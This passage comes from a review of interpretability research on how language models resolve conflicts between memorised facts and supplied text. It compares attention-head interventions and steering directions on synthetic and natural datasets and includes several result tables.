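This might not carry over to retrieved text. A web page may give the contradictory answer several times, in different words, or only by implication, so it may not have one position where such heads can act. For similar reasons, Hagström and colleagues doubt that components found on synthetic data matter more generally. But they inferred this from how differently the models behaved and didn't examine any heads on DRUID. Their only check of heads used CounterFact again. Switching heads off in Pythia had about the same effect whether the model completed a sentence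 or judged a claim. This suggests that the form of the task matters little, but it doesn't show whether the kind of text matters.

The best reply to this doubt is that researchers can't locate a mechanism without the control that synthetic conflicts provide. If two prompts differ in length, style and topic, a difference inside the model could come from any of these instead of the conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* gives an example. One of the methods it uses copies internal activations from a prompt without a conflict into a prompt with one, and both prompts must involve the same answer. The researchers could find such pairs among their invented biographies but not among questions about real people and things, so they dropped the method for those questions.

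Both sides have a point, because finding a mechanism and showing that it matters are separate tasks. Researchers could use synthetic prompts to find components and then test those components on real text. They may not need to write the contrasting sentences themselves, since Wikipedia's edit histories contain pairs of sentences in which an editor changed a single fact. *MOLDCAST* and DynamicQA's disputable questions were both built from these histories. A model may have learned both versions of a fact in training, but a closed-book check would remove many of those cases.

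### Do the findings transfer?

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the study by Ortu and colleagues, who reported keeping only facts that the model completed correctly. But GPT-2's top prediction was the true word for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, so in nearly half of them the false statement didn't conflict with any clear memory. After proper filtering, the main findings still held for GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, attention heads were much less specialized. One head strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true one was spread across many heads.

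The findings also depended on details of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, the false word's score fell markedly. This fits their suspicion that the models were largely copying the end of a sentence they had just read. More than half of the original prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and some gave away the true answer in the subject, as in "Honda SFX, produced by". Adjusting the same heads didn't work on subjects that were scarce in the original data. All of these tests used synthetic conflicts, so the mechanism didn't fully transfer even among synthetic texts.

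*CUB* (Hagström, Kim et al., 2025) tested seven techniques meant to improve how models use supplied text. They include better prompts, further training and PH3, which switches off attention heads associated with either memory or context. The data came from CounterFact-style sentences, Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, and DRUID. The table shows how often six models gave the answer that a contradictory text called for, before and after PH3 switched off heads associated with memory.

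| Model | CounterFact | Natural Questions, swapped | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4% → 99.4% | 37.6% → 36.4% | 7.3% → 11.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.5% → 89.7% | 43.9% → 46.3% | 9.4% → 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1% → 99.0% | 41.1% → 40.9% | 11.6% → 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 31.7% → 42.5% | 62.8% → 59.9% | 70.3% → 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% → 96.3% | 65.6% → 63.6% | 23.6% → 50.1% |
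| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 25.9% → 84.0% | 65.0% → 64.4% | 57.1% → 54.7% |

The average gain was 35 points on CounterFact, but the technique made almost no difference on Natural Questions. Both sets of conflicts are synthetic, so the results may differ because CounterFact uses single sentences and Natural Questions uses full passages. On DRUID, two models improved by more than 26 points, while three got slightly worse. On evidence that CUB counts as correct and relevant, the two that improved fell from 84.7% to 63.8% and from 91.8% to 83.4%.

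DRUID's evidence is natural, but CUB doesn't really use it to test conflicts with memory. CUB counts 56% of the DRUID items as conflicting, compared with 12% in the original study. Many of these items contain insufficient evidence, and their expected answer is "None". A higher score on them may therefore mean that a model has become better at declining to judge.

The default prompt is also a simpler explanation for the large gains on CounterFact. In CUB, that prompt was just the sentence to complete, whereas the prompts for the other two datasets had instructions and worked examples. Once the researchers chose a better prompt, every model followed at least 92.8% of the contradictory CounterFact sentences. GPT-4.1 rose from 25.7% to 95.6%, while its score on swapped Natural Questions passages fell from 54.2% to 49.2%. Changing a model's internals may therefore add little when a clear instruction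 would be enough.

### Conflicting memories and a steering direction

*Where Knowledge Collides*, from January 2026, examines conflicts within a model's memory. The researchers trained four existing models further on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as which university they attended. They also trained a twin of each model without the contradictory versions. They then tested two ways to switch the conflicted model from one learned answer to the other. The first copied one layer's activations from the twin into the conflicted model, and the second amplified 30 attention heads that favoured the desired answer. The table shows how often each succeeded.

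| Model | One layer: invented people | One layer: DynamicQA | Heads: invented people | Heads: DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

The conflict showed up in the last few layers with both datasets, but the interventions worked less well on DynamicQA. The researchers suggest this is because its subjects had already appeared in the models' original training data, in ways nobody controlled. Scoring may also account for some of the gap. For the invented people, the model only had to produce the right first token, while for DynamicQA it had to produce the whole answer.

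Only the subjects of these conflicts are reliably real, although the researchers describe the conflicts as real-world. In most of DynamicQA the second answer is a substitute, and the researchers trained the model on both answers to put them in its memory. The test therefore shows the effect of making the subjects familiar while the conflicts stay mostly synthetic.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a single direction in a model's internal states that controls the choice between memory and text. They gave models questions from Natural Questions both alone and with a passage containing a swapped answer. Subtracting the average internal state with the passage, h(passage), from the average without it, h(alone), gives the direction v:

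v = h(alone) − h(passage)

When the model answers a new question, the researchers add a multiple of v to its internal state at one layer. A positive multiple should make the model rely more on its memory, and a negative one more on the text.

On the swapped passages, a positive multiple of the direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of memorized answers from 33.7% to 56.8%. The same direction also worked on other datasets of synthetic conflicts, but very unevenly. Memorized answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, which also contains false statements about known facts, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact.

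Lou and colleagues also tested the direction on two benchmarks for retrieval-augmented generation. RGB uses deliberately false evidence, so it counts as synthetic here, while CRAG uses real retrieved passages, which may be outdated or only partly relevant. The table shows scores before and after they steered each model towards the supplied text.

| Model | RGB | CRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% → 82.0% | 23.7% → 25.8% |
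| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% → 79.0% | 27.5% → 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0% → 88.0% | 26.6% → 27.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0% → 86.0% | 27.3% → 28.5% |

The gains were 5 to 20 points on RGB and 1.1 to 2.5 on CRAG. Some of the CRAG gains are about as large as the reported margins of error, and for Llama a control direction from randomly split data reached 24.7%. The CRAG gains may be small because few of its questions involve a conflict, rather than because the direction fails on natural text. Steering towards the text can mainly help where the model would otherwise have ignored it, and Lou and colleagues don't report how many CRAG questions involve a conflict. If only one in ten did, a gain of two points would be substantial.

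On questions that the models had answered correctly and that came with no contradictory passage, steering towards the text also reduced accuracy from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. If most retrieved evidence agrees with the model, as in DRUID, losses of this size could outweigh the gains. The slight rise on CRAG suggests that the losses may be smaller when the model has real documents to read. A more direct test would apply the steering direction while a model reads real documents known to contradict its answer. The procedure of Kortukov and colleagues can supply such documents for any model.
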